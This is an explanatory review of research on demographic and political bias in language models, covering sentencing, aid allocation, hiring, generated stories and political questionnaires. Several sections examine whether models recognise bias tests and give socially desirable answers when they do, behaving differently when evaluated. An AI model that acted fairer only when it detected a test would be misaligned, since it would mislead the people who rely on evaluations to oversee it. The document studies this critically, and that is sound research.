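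With 96 comparisons per model and a 5% significance threshold, about five would be significant by chance alone. Fourteen of the fifteen models in the main test had more significant results than chance could plausibly explain, and demographic details produced more bias than other details. Models were generally more lenient towards women when sex made a significant difference, and tended to give longer sentences to people registered in rural areas when household registration did. Both patterns match earlier research on human courts.

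Models whose sentences were closer to those of real judges were also more biased, which suggests that they learned the disparities along with the sentencing practice. The models still missed the real sentence by 65 months on average. Hu and colleagues didn't ask the models whether sex or registration should affect a sentence.

Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 recent models play jurors in 500 invented American cases. Each juror had a biography and a political score from −5 (conservative) to 5 (liberal), and each defendant had a score for which side would sympathise with them more. The fit between a juror and a defendant is the product of their scores, so a defendant at 4 has a fit of 12 with a juror at 3 and −12 with a juror at −3. Jurors were generally more lenient towards defendants who fitted them, and conservative jurors gave harsher verdicts than liberal ones.

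This is weak evidence about the models' own preferences, because Wu told them what kind of juror to play and did not ask for their own views of the defendants. A model that judges harshly when playing a conservative juror may be imitating such jurors accurately. The two defendants in a case also differ in several ways, such as wealth and family, so they are not a matched pair.

The Chinese cases provide clearer evidence about a single attribute than the tweets do, and they show that models can treat defendants differently even when the attribute is stated explicitly. They can't show whether a model would react to the same attribute if it had to infer it. Dialect tests can show this, but they don't reveal exactly what the model inferred. The amount of other information matters too. In Hofmann and colleagues' bare prompts, death sentences tended to be more common for women than for men, whereas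 Hu and colleagues found more lenient treatment of women with full case files. The models, countries and penalties all differ, but a tweet also contains much less relevant information than a case file, and none of these studies included a defendant's dialect in a case file.

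## Dividing aid money when the comparison is obvious or disguised

The dialect tests hid race by leaving it out of the prompt, but a test can also give every person a name that signals race and hide the comparison among other differences. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) did this with fictional appeals from people who needed money for medical bills, rent or education. Lukk wrote the appeals by hand, using nearly 1.3 million real GoFundMe campaigns as a guide to length and content, and gave them to fourteen models from seven developers, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each name signalled one of four racial groups and a gender, and people in an earlier survey had rated the names as sounding similarly competent and hardworking.

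The models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals by priority, and divided $10,000 among several claimants. They answered with numbers only, mostly with little or no reasoning. In a transparent test, the appeals in a prompt are identical except for the attribute being tested, so the comparison is obvious. In a disguised test, each claimant also has a different story.

Lukk expected the models' training to make them avoid open bias, but did not ask them whether race or gender should affect who gets aid. The study therefore shows how the models' choices change when the comparison is harder to see, but not whether those choices contradict what the models say.

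### Measuring the effect of a name in a disguised test

A single disguised prompt proves nothing, because a woman who gets more money than a man may just have the more pressing story. The effect of gender becomes measurable when the same stories appear again with the names and positions swapped. Suppose a model divides $10,000 between two people who can't pay their rent, one who lost a job and one whose car was wrecked in an accident. It gives $1,000 more to the person who lost the job, $200 more to whoever comes first, and $100 more to a woman than to a man. Lukk's four arrangements for two claimants would then give these results:

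| Prompt | Listed first | Listed second | Woman's amount minus man's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Woman, lost job | Man, wrecked car | 1,000 + 200 + 100 = $1,300 |
| 2 | Man, lost job | Woman, wrecked car | −1,000 − 200 + 100 = −$1,100 |
| 3 | Woman, wrecked car | Man, lost job | −1,000 + 200 + 100 = −$700 |
| 4 | Man, wrecked car | Woman, lost job | 1,000 − 200 + 100 = $900 |

The average is $100, which is the true effect of gender, because the story and the position each help the woman twice and hurt her twice, so their effects cancel out. For race, Lukk used sets of four prompts with four claimants each. In each set, every racial group appears once with each story and once in each position, a layout statisticians call a Graeco-Latin square.

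### Equal shares for identical appeals

Most models gave every claimant the same amount in the transparent tests, but equal splits were much rarer in the disguised tests. The table shows the share of prompts for which the median model split the money equally, and the average difference in dollars between groups.

| Attribute | Equal splits, transparent | Equal splits, disguised | Average gap, transparent | Average gap, disguised |
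| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race | 100% | 2% | $36 | $121 |
| Gender | 100% | 28% | $25 | $102 |

Grok 4.20 was the main exception, splitting the money equally in only about a third of the transparent prompts about race. The gaps are small even in the disguised tests, at about 5% of an equal share ($2,500) in the race tests and about 2% of an equal share ($5,000) in the gender tests.

Lukk concludes that transparent tests understate the disparities that models produce. That is plausible, but the dollar figures make the evidence for it look stronger than it is. Each gap is an average of absolute differences, which ignores who gained, so chance differences in favour of different groups don't cancel out. A model with no racial preference would still show some gap in a disguised test, where the amounts vary, and none in a transparent test where it splits the money equally. Disguised prompts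 with four names from the same group would measure this chance gap, but the benchmark's seven types of prompt don't include these.

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) prove in *AgentFairBench* that even if a model treats six groups alike, the spread between the highest and lowest groups will average about 2.25 times the difference between two repeated runs. A researcher who uses repeated runs to estimate chance variation would therefore find a disparity that isn't there.

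Lukk gives three possible explanations for the equal splits. The models may detect a test and give the socially desirable answer. They may respond to a resemblance between the prompt and bias tests in their training data, without inferring the prompt's purpose. Or they may split the money equally because that is the right response to identical needs.

Lukk objects to the last explanation, arguing that the principle should apply equally when the comparison is hard to see. But four different stories require a judgement that four identical appeals do not, and a slight preference can affect that judgement even if the principle stays the same.

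### When ratings and rankings disagree

The direction of the bias also depended on whether the models rated or ranked the appeals. When they rated appeals one at a time, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White ones, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. When they ranked appeals side by side, Asian claimants came 0.067 places lower than White ones. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 places lower, though this difference could be due to chance, and Black claimants did about as well as White ones.

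Lukk argues that such differences in format can explain why earlier studies of the same models reached opposite conclusions. However, the effects are tiny. A loss of 0.067 places is equivalent to dropping one place in about every fifteen rankings. The reversal is clear only for Asian claimants. Black claimants had the largest advantage in the ratings and lost it in the rankings, but they did not fall behind.

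In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took twelve invented profiles per field from Morla and colleagues and added the 40 names Lukk used. Five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated each profile, made a yes-or-no decision about it and ranked profiles in groups of four. The study took 40,726 requests. Like Lukk, Vohra and Ravikiran did not ask the models for their views on race or gender.

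The 36 planned comparisons covered four groups in three fields and three formats, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. A small rating advantage is still possible. Black names raised hiring scores by 0.047 points, about half of Lukk's figure, and lending scores by 0.045. The lending estimate has a 95% interval of 0.016 to 0.074 and would be clearly significant as a single test.

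The yes-or-no hiring decisions showed almost no difference between Black and White names. The gap was 0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.2, but this estimate is less precise than it looks because it is based on only twelve profiles.

### What the null results rule out

Vohra and Ravikiran used equivalence tests to find out how large an effect they could have missed. These tests check whether the data exclude an effect of a chosen size, and Vohra and Ravikiran chose Lukk's effects of 0.090 rating points and 0.067 ranking places. The ratings exclude an advantage of 0.090 points for Black applicants in all three fields, though only narrowly in hiring, where the limit is 0.084.

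The first hiring rankings were too imprecise, so the researchers added 3,000 prompts after seeing the result. The combined difference between Black and White applicants was 0.008 places, and the data rule out a difference above 0.052. In lending and triage, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.132 and 0.232 places, respectively, so it could have missed a penalty the size of Lukk's.

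Vohra and Ravikiran overstate the hiring result when they say it rules out any ranking penalty as large as the one in the aid study. Their precise estimate compares Black with White applicants, but Lukk found the ranking penalty for Asian claimants and none for Black ones. Vohra and Ravikiran give no equally precise estimate for Asian job applicants, so a small penalty for them remains possible.

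To check their method, they also added artificial disparities of four sizes to the triage rankings. The analysis clearly recovered the two largest but could not distinguish the two smallest from zero. The disputed effects are about as small as those two.

The two studies also differ in that Lukk required a strict ranking, while Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, show how much this can matter. They had nine open models compare résumés with and without a passage on activities and interests, which in most versions hinted at the applicant's ethnic background. When they banned ties, the models mostly picked the résumé listed first, and the selection rate relative to an Anglo comparator was 0.39, which would normally suggest severe discrimination. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models tied at least 94% of the pairs and the disparity disappeared.

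The rule on ties probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement about ranking, though. The models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study gave no ties on the disguised prompts, although ties were allowed. Yet when Vohra and Ravikiran recalculated Lukk's penalty for Asian claimants, it was larger in the disguised tests (0.075 places) than in the transparent ones (0.050).

The quality of the competing applications may matter more. Lukk chose stories of roughly equal merit, while Vohra and Ravikiran mixed four levels of quality in each disguised prompt. As in the résumé tests, a name may affect the choice more when the decision is close.

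Vohra and Ravikiran also gave Lukk's original appeals to their five models. Asian claimants ranked 0.064 places lower, and Black claimants were rated 0.193 points higher. Both effects go in the same direction as Lukk's, but either could be due to chance. The researchers conjecture that something about the aid appeals produces the reversal.

### Candidates who differ only in a hobby

If models tie candidates of different races to conceal a preference, they should have less reason to tie candidates who differ in something harmless. Vohra and Ravikiran tested this with four applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, under names of the same race and gender. The models tied the candidates in all of these prompts, just as they did whenever identical applications carried names from four racial groups. A tie therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is concealing a preference.

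In some transparent prompts, Lukk instead compared appeals that differed only in why the person needed help. For example, one driver had been in an accident and another had crashed after drinking. The median model split the money equally in only 3% of these prompts. Lukk took this as evidence that equal splitting is specific to race and gender. Unlike a hobby, though, the cause of a need is something donors may care about.

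Both results fit a simpler rule, that models treat people equally when those people differ only in something irrelevant to the decision. This makes the charitable explanation of equal splitting more likely. But the evidence comes from different models doing different tasks, and neither study asked models to divide money between people who differed only in a hobby.

Vohra and Ravikiran stop short of endorsing this explanation. When they asked the models what the hobby prompts were for, the models usually described them as bias tests too. Identical applications always coincided with apparent recognition of a test, so the experiment can't show which caused the ties.

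### Being listed first

The first applicant listed in a disguised prompt ranked 0.11 places higher on average. This advantage was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or gender on the rankings. The estimates are too uncertain to show that position mattered more, but it mattered at least about as much as the race and gender effects the study was designed to find.

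Rotating the order stops position from favouring one group, but a strong effect of position can still hide a preference. In *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025), GPT-4o-mini chose the résumé in its favoured position in 92.8% of comparisons between a man and a woman, so gender could change few of the results. For comparisons within one gender, the figure was 93.6%. The favoured position depended on the quality of the résumés. GPT-4o-mini and two other models from 2024 tended to choose the first of two strong résumés and the second of two weak ones.

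The order of résumés would be fairly harmless if it only broke ties, but it can also make a model reject the candidate it otherwise prefers. Yin and colleagues tested for this by comparing a setting at which models nearly always give their most likely answer with one that makes their answers more varied. A model that picks whichever résumé comes first at the predictable setting could be indifferent between the two. But if it picks one résumé significantly more often at the varied setting, it has a preference that the order had overridden. In one such case, a model was 1.5 times as likely to choose one résumé as the other.

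### An effect of wording that disappeared

Vohra and Ravikiran also reworded the instructions for part of the hiring test, and the new wording seemed to make the models biased. With one version, applications under Black names averaged 3.01 points and those under White names 3.43. In the main experiment, which used the original wording, the scores had been almost the same.

The difference came from how the researchers had assigned names to applications, not from the new wording. They had used a repeating pattern, which in this smaller set gave Black names to weaker applications. With the original instructions, the applications that later received Black names had already averaged 2.96, and those that later received White names 3.39. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the two groups on the same applications, each new wording had almost no effect. They then gave every application the same number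 of names from each group and again found no effect.

Matched pairs are meant to prevent this kind of confound, but it arose in an experiment designed to check whether the main result was robust. A subset of prompts can be unbalanced even when the full set is balanced.

### Whether models recognise a bias test

Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether models recognised the tests by showing each model its earlier prompt in a new conversation and asking what the prompt was for. One version of the question was multiple choice, with options such as routine processing, a test of fairness and "cannot determine". In the other, the models answered in their own words. The table shows how often the models identified the prompt as a test of fairness or bias.

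| Ranking prompt | Multiple choice | Own words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical applications, names from four racial groups | 100% | 89% |
| Identical applications, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, names from four racial groups | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, names from one group | 74% | 5% |

The disguise seems to hide the racial comparison from models. They chose "fairness" as a multiple-choice answer for most disguised tests, but they chose it about as often when there was no racial comparison to find, and they hardly ever mentioned it unless the prompt suggested it. The answers in the models' own words are also uncertain evidence, because the researchers classified them with a keyword rule that nobody has validated. Like any later explanation, neither kind of answer shows what happened during the original decision.

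A model may also respond differently to something that looks like a bias test without inferring that it is one. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, gave six open models short prompts about a person with a physical feature, such as long hair or a moustache, and measured which pronouns the models expected. Some versions mentioned gender, for instance by asking for the "gendered pronoun" that came to mind instead of the "word". Others added an explicit instruction. The measure of change was

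shift = ½ × Σ |P₁(g) − P₂(g)|

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of "he", "she" or "they" under two versions of a prompt. If "he" falls from 60% to 30% and "they" rises from 20% to 50%, the shift is 0.3. Most models averaged about 0.5. Prompts that looked more like gender-bias tests made "he" less likely and "they" more likely.

Gao and Kreiss also made gender more prominent in two published bias tests, and the measured bias changed substantially, sometimes reversing direction. They argue that this could happen without models being aware of a test, because models could have learned how texts about gender bias usually read. But asking for a gendered pronoun is also a different task from asking for a word, so some of the shift may come from the change in task rather than from the prompts' resemblance to a test.

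Evidence on whether models can generally recognise tests is also mixed. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 37 open models classify conversations as tests or real use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Tests often have a recognisable format, such as multiple choice, so the researchers also used material in which tests and ordinary requests each appeared in formal and casual formats. The best score fell to 0.622, and several models that had done well fell to about chance. The study did not include the largest commercial models, which may be better at recognising tests.

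Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found the same problem in Llama 3.1 8B. A classifier was trained to tell tests from ordinary chats using the model's internal states. It labelled 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests when they were formatted like a benchmark. When the training examples separated format from purpose, this error fell to 7.2%. The model's internal states may therefore contain some information about purpose, but earlier studies could easily have mistaken a reaction to format for recognition of a test.

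In one experiment in *Value Leakage*, a note telling models that they were being evaluated greatly reduced their bias. But models don't need to recognise a test for their bias to fall. When Vohra and Ravikiran switched on reasoning for two models, the advantage for Black names in the hiring ratings fell from 0.075 points to 0.009, while the models identified tests about as often as before.

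## Writing stories with unspecified characters

The hiring and aid prompts all described people, so a model could detect which groups they belonged to. When a prompt asks for a story about a surgeon, a pupil or a criminal without describing the character, the model has to fill in the details, and researchers record the gender, race or background it supplies. One story about a male surgeon doesn't show a preference, since any character needs some traits. Researchers therefore send the same prompt many times, each time in a fresh conversation, and count how often each kind of character appears. The most common kind is the model's default.

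### Star students and struggling students

Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, collected 500,000 stories of up to 100 words from five models in 2023, including ChatGPT and Claude 2.0. The stories took place in classrooms, at work, or between friends, siblings and partners. Half the prompts gave the characters equal status, and the other half put one of them in a stronger position, for example by asking for a star student who mentors a struggling one. The researchers did not ask the models for their views of any group. The table shows how often some names appeared in the classroom stories, across all five models.

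| Name | Equal footing | Star student | Struggling student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 |

Maria was the struggling student in about 18% of these 75,000 unequal stories. Shieh and colleagues measure such patterns with a subordination ratio:

ratio = P(group | the person helped) / P(group | the helper)

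A value of 1 means the group appears equally often in both roles. For individual names, the ratio is 0.54 for Sarah, 37 for Maria and 184 for Juan. Juan's figure depends on only 12 stories in which he was the star. The paper's largest ratios, some above 1,000, also come from groups that rarely appear as helpers.

The prompts have a confound. In the paper's printed examples, the helper is "American" and the person helped has no stated nationality. A model could treat this as a contrast and make the person helped a foreigner, and in the published stories Maria has just moved from Mexico and Ahmed comes from Cairo. But this doesn't easily explain the results for Jamal, a name that suggests a Black American and was given to the struggling student five times as often as to the star.

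### From a name to a group

To code the stories, Shieh and colleagues had a specially trained version of ChatGPT 3.5 pick out the characters' names, pronouns and titles. A "she" or a "Mr" settled the gender. For race, they mainly used the records of 27 million Florida voters who had stated their own race, and worked out how people with each first name divide between groups. They then split each character accordingly:

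share of a race = (1/n) × Σ P(race | name)

where the sum runs over all n characters. Sarah is 74.9% White by this method, so every Sarah counts as 0.749 of a White character.

Splitting each name among racial groups avoids treating every Sarah as White, but it can't identify the race of a particular character. A Black character called Sarah still counts as mostly White. A model that wrote only about Sarahs and Johns, in a ratio of three to two, would score 80% White. The five models scored between 71% and 84% White in the equal stories, so their casts may have been less diverse than these figures suggest.

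Gender is easier to code, though a pronoun may refer to another character, and some stories have no gendered pronouns. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found that 15.9% of their stories about people of a stated gender used the first person and no gendered pronouns. They had a small language model judge the gender instead. Its answer matched the stated gender in 90.5% of cases and was the opposite gender in 5.5%. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked for the character's full name and coded gender from the name, which was 98.77% accurate in a check of 3,000 stories.

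### More women at work

Chen and colleagues asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, for the opening of a story about a person in one of 106 occupations. Each model wrote 75 stories per occupation. Women were at least 80% of the main characters in 35 occupations, while men reached that level in only five. For all ten models, the share of male characters was lower than the share of men in US labour statistics, by 14 to 29 percentage points on average.

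The models added women to most jobs but kept the familiar order of occupations. Chen and colleagues ranked the occupations by their share of men and compared this ranking with one from labour statistics and one from a survey of how masculine people think each job is. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, agreement with the survey ranged from 0.46 to 0.74, and agreement with the statistics from 0.34 to 0.66. Every model was closer to the survey, though the difference was small for GPT-4o (0.57 against 0.54), and the statistics are coarser because they give writers and authors a single figure.

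Chen and colleagues attribute the extra female characters to training done after the base model was built. Their evidence is that GPT-2 XL, a model from before such training was common, made 82% of its characters male. GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size, age and training text, so the comparison is weak.

Gadhia and colleagues tested a single model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, at four stages of its training. At each stage, the model wrote 2,400 stories about people in 15 occupations. Compared with the base model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after training on example conversations, 2.77 times as high after training on preferred replies, and 3.14 times as high after a final stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. If half of the base model's characters had been women, odds 3.14 times as high would mean that 76% were women after the final stage.

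However, the base model received a different prompt because it can't follow instructions. It had to continue a first-person description, while the later versions were asked to write a story. This difference could explain some of the initial jump. The later increases don't have this problem, but they are small relative to their uncertainty. The base model already wrote a higher share of women than labour statistics show for nearly all of the 84 occupations studied, so later training can't be the only source of the surplus.

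### One set of lawyers, three baselines

Whether a cast of characters is biased depends on what it should look like. Suppose a model writes 100 stories about a lawyer. Women make up 39% of US lawyers in the labour statistics that *Evaluating Gender, Racial, and Age Biases in Large Language Models* (Mirza, Kulkarni and Jadhav, 2024) uses. None of these studies counted lawyers in fiction, so the last row below uses a ratio from 300 popular children's books, in which male animal characters appeared twice as often as female ones, according to ScienceAlert.

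| Baseline | Women expected | If the model writes 39 women | If it writes 50 | If it writes 99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares | 50 | 11 too few | fair | 49 too many |
| Labour statistics | 39 | fair | 11 too many | 60 too many |
| Share in fiction | 33 | 6 too many | 17 too many | 66 too many |

The choice of baseline determines whether a moderately uneven cast counts as skewed, but an extremely uneven cast is skewed whichever baseline is used. In Mirza and colleagues' test, Gemini 1.5 Pro made 99% of its lawyers women. Claude 3 Opus wrote no male software engineers or chief executives, although men hold 80% and 69% of those jobs. The prompt asked for an "inspiring" story, which may have encouraged the models to write about women succeeding in male professions. Butchers and farmers were still nearly all men.

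Labour statistics are a suitable guide to characters' genders in a realistic story, while an equal split between men and women suits a set of stories meant to show children what they could become. Neither approach is clearly suitable for criminals. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) reported that GPT-2 tended to make criminals male and noted that men accounted for 73% of US arrests in 2017. A model that matched those figures would reflect arrests accurately, but it would also repeat any unfairness in how they were made.

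The choice of baseline also matters for race. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) examined four models' profiles of invented workers in 41 occupations. Compared with labour statistics, White workers were underrepresented by about 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, while Hispanic and Asian workers were overrepresented by 17 and 12. White workers were still the majority in most occupations, so the default worker was usually White.

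### Hardly any female animals

*Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026) found that six models rarely made talking animals female in stories, which suggests that models don't simply prefer women. The researchers gave the models the start of a story in which a talking animal says it must go somewhere, such as a river or a kitchen. They varied the animal and the place and collected 23,800 continuations. The models made 2.2% of the animals female and 40.6% male. For the rest, they wrote "it" or repeated the animal's name. GPT-5.1 made 65.2% of its animals male, compared with 40.2% for GPT-4o.

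In an earlier survey, about 1,300 people completed nearly the same story, and 13.4% of them made the animal female. Finkley and colleagues conclude that models are six times less likely to do so, but the survey used only the river version of the story. In the models' river stories, 2.8% of the animals were female, so people made the animal female nearly five times as often. The models also wrote fewer male animals than people did in that setting (31.6% against 39.8%). Among animals with a gender, a quarter were female in people's stories and only 8% in the models' stories, so the models' frequent use of "it" doesn't fully explain the shortage of female animals.

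### What models say about their characters

None of the studies above asked the models who suits the jobs or roles in the stories, so it is unknown whether a model that writes 99 female lawyers would deny favouring women as lawyers. The ten models in *BiasLab* openly favoured female managers, so a model that writes female characters by default could also say that it favours women when asked directly.

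*Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (Jin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) provides an indirect comparison by turning questions from BBQ into stories for ten models to continue. In one, a man and a woman leave graduate school. "One" plans to marry and adopt children, and "the other" has an offer of work from an uncle. The model's continuation usually shows which is the man and which is the woman. In English, the share of stories with stereotyped assignments was 10 to 18 percentage points higher than the share with reversed ones. Models with less bias on the original multiple-choice questions did not write less biased stories.

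Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, came closest to asking a direct question. They collected about 650,000 stories in ten languages from 23 models. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as a low income, and three language models then extracted the others from the story. The researchers looked for pairs of attributes with a high lift:

lift = P(b | a) / P(b)

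Twelve of the 23 models linked finance, business and law with being Jewish. Characters in those fields were Jewish 8.8 times as often as characters in general.

The researchers then described the links to 247 people in Britain and to the same 23 models, and asked whether each one reinforced a harmful stereotype. People's and models' ratings agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.62. Every model rated some of the links it had written as harmful. This is inconsistent, but it isn't quite a gap as defined here, because calling a stereotype harmful is not the same as denying a preference. A model could consider a link harmful but also common in life, and write it for realism.

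Lift also uses the model's own average as its baseline, so it detects default characters poorly. The study required a lift of at least 2. If half of all characters are women, an occupation reaches 2 only when all of its characters are women. If a model made every character a woman, every occupation would have a lift of 1.

In an earlier project, *Phare*, some of the same researchers also asked models whether the patterns in their own stories were stereotypes (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025). Neither project included the obvious comparison for the stories, which would be to ask models who suits a role.

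### Habit, correction or preference

A model can have a default without having an opinion behind it. When a story needs a name, the model has a probability for each possible name, and "Sarah" may be only slightly more probable than the others. If the model nearly always picks the most probable name, that small difference is enough to put a Sarah in nearly every story. Temperature, the setting that controls how varied a model's choices are, should then affect the result. OLMo 3 did write fewer women at higher temperatures, but temperature made little difference to the choice of animals.

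Correction is a better explanation for the increase during OLMo 3's later training, as it may be for the preference for women in résumé tests. It would also explain why OLMo 3 7B wrote a higher share of women than in the labour statistics for most occupations, yet made 11.5% of its animals male and 3.2% female in Finkley and colleagues' study. Developers have good reason to worry about stories in which every doctor is a man, but much less reason to think about the gender of animals.

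The training data offer little evidence of deliberate correction, though. In the example conversations used to train OLMo 3, female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and mentions of the 15 occupations were mostly male. In a statement from the University of Washington (2026), Walsh hypothesized that companies use neutral wording to avoid gender bias in ambiguous cases, but the study included no base models that could test this. Nearly half the people in the survey also avoided giving the animal a gender.

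Even if a default counts as a preference, it is weak evidence that a model would favour the same group when something is at stake, because a fictional character gains nothing from being in a story. The roles in the stories Shieh and colleagues studied are more informative, because they repeatedly show one group needing another's help.

### Asking for variety

Users can change the characters a model writes, but asking for diverse characters may not reduce harmful stereotypes. Le Jeune and colleagues found about as many harmful links when they asked for diverse characters as when they gave no instruction. Telling models to avoid stereotypes did reduce the harmful links. The stereotypes also varied by language, and about half of a typical model's harmful links appeared in no more than two of the ten languages.

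Asking for a story about a woman guarantees a female character, but it does not guarantee that the stories will be varied. When Gadhia and colleagues specified the character's gender, post-training made OLMo 3's stories about men considerably more varied in content. Its stories about women became slightly more varied after the first stage of post-training, but by the later stages they were no more varied than the base model's.

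Someone who generates many stories can also correct imbalances across the whole set. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) used models' own explanations of imbalances to guide new stories. With this method, Claude produced exactly 12 women and 12 men in 21 of 25 occupations. Independent coin tosses would give an exact split in only about four of the 25 (16%), so Claude's characters were not independent draws with equal odds. With the same method, GPT-4 Turbo wrote more women than men in 68% of occupations and more men than women in none.

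## Political opinions and value rankings under different answer formats

Few of the story experiments asked the models for their views. Researchers studying politics often ask models political questions directly, but seldom check whether the answers match what the models do in a practical task. The direct answers are also hard to interpret, because many models decline to take sides unless researchers force them to.

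The most widely used questionnaire is the Political Compass Test, a public website with 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents must answer each one with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree". The website converts the answers into an economic score from left (−10) to right (10) and a social score from libertarian (−10) to authoritarian (10). It cannot score a reply that sets out the arguments on both sides, so researchers usually order the model to pick one of the four options. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that ten of the twelve earlier studies that gave the test to language models had done this.

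### Answers with and without pressure

In January 2024, Röttger and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test to ten models without ordering them to pick an option. Three of the four OpenAI models never picked one, and even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, did so for just 76% of the statements. The researchers read 100 of the replies without a valid choice. In 95 of them, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides. Forcing a choice prevents models from presenting themselves as neutral in this way.

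Pressure got some models to choose an option. When told that the user would otherwise lose their job, one version of GPT-3.5 chose one for 98% of the statements, while GPT-4 still hardly ever did. The scores also changed with the wording. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to state its opinion instead of asking how it perceived each statement, its economic score moved from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4, which is further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's 2020 chart. However, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B both stayed on the left-libertarian side with all ten wordings.

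In the last experiment, the two models expressed their opinions in free text, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 switched sides on 19 of the 62 statements and Mistral on 23, and every switch was from agreeing to disagreeing. Random variation would have produced switches in both directions, so the multiple-choice format probably encouraged the models to agree. The free-text prompts removed the four options but still required the models to take a clear stance.

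### Averaging over many wordings

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, designed a score that a habit of agreeing can't distort. They combined statements from the Political Compass with others from the World Values Survey, an established academic survey, for a total of 89. Each statement had three versions, one of which reversed its political meaning, and ten possible introductions. Eleven models gave 88,110 responses, mostly in their own words, and a classifier labelled each as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. The score is

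bias = ½ × [(A_right − D_right) − (A_left − D_left)]

where A and D are the shares of right-wing or left-wing statements that the model agreed and disagreed with. Suppose a model agrees with 60% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, and does the reverse for right-wing ones. Its score is ½ × (−0.4 − 0.4), or −0.4, on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A model that agrees with 60% of both kinds and disagrees with 20% of both scores 0.

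Most of the instruction-tuned models leaned left, and no model clearly leaned right. The furthest left was about halfway from the centre to the left end of the scale, while GPT-4 was close to the centre. The base models averaged around zero, but their scores were unstable. Llama 2 7B looked moderately left-wing with one introduction and strongly right-wing with another. GPT-3.5 also looked more left-wing on the Political Compass than on the World Values Survey.

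Because responses could be classified as neutral, this is better evidence of a lean than a forced choice would be. But Faulborn and colleagues discarded about a third of the responses because the classifier labeled them with low confidence. If hedged replies were harder to classify, the remaining responses would understate how often the models hedged.

In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) returned to the Political Compass, testing eight open models in 14 languages with 300 combinations of wording and format per test condition. They first worked out the website's secret scoring formula by submitting 372 random sets of answers. Under this formula, a model that always chose the first option, "strongly disagree", would get a social score of 4.36, which looks clearly authoritarian. They therefore reversed the options and their labels in turn, so that a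 preference for a position or a letter would cancel out.

They also calculated the share of a model's individual answers that pointed in the left or libertarian direction. A model whose answers did not depend on the statements would score 50%.

| Model | Economic answers pointing left | Social answers pointing libertarian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 57% |
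| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 70% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 55% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 59% | 60% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 65% | 64% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 67% | 69% |

The smallest model scored near the centre overall, but these figures suggest that its answers did not detectably depend on the content. A central score is therefore poor evidence of moderate views. The larger models leaned more consistently in one direction, though nearly a third of their answers still went the other way.

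Scores also depended on how the question was asked. Changing the language often shifted them by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Letting models write an answer before classifying it moved the average economic score 0.65 points to the left, which could be chance. When the Qwen models also reasoned first, the shift was 1.91 points. These last two comparisons used only 12 matching prompts per model.

### From a questionnaire to a vote

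Political questionnaires cover policies in general terms, whereas a vote decides one proposal. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compared the two in Switzerland, which holds several national referendums a year. For the direct questions, 66 models answered Smartvote, a questionnaire that Swiss politicians also complete. For the embedded choice, flagship models read the official summaries of 48 real referendums and voted yes or no.

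On the questionnaire, the models were to the left of the average member of parliament. The eight flagship models with usable votes agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte. In the referendums, they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. Neither format had a neutral option, so the forced choice alone can't explain the difference.

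Knowledge of the results might explain part of it. The referendums took place between 2021 and 2026, and GPT-5.4 chose the winning side in 47 of the 48, including 92% of the close ones. A model trained on text reporting the results could reproduce them without weighing the proposals. Two other models seemed biased against change of any kind. Grok 4.20 voted yes only three times and Mistral Large eight times, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates.

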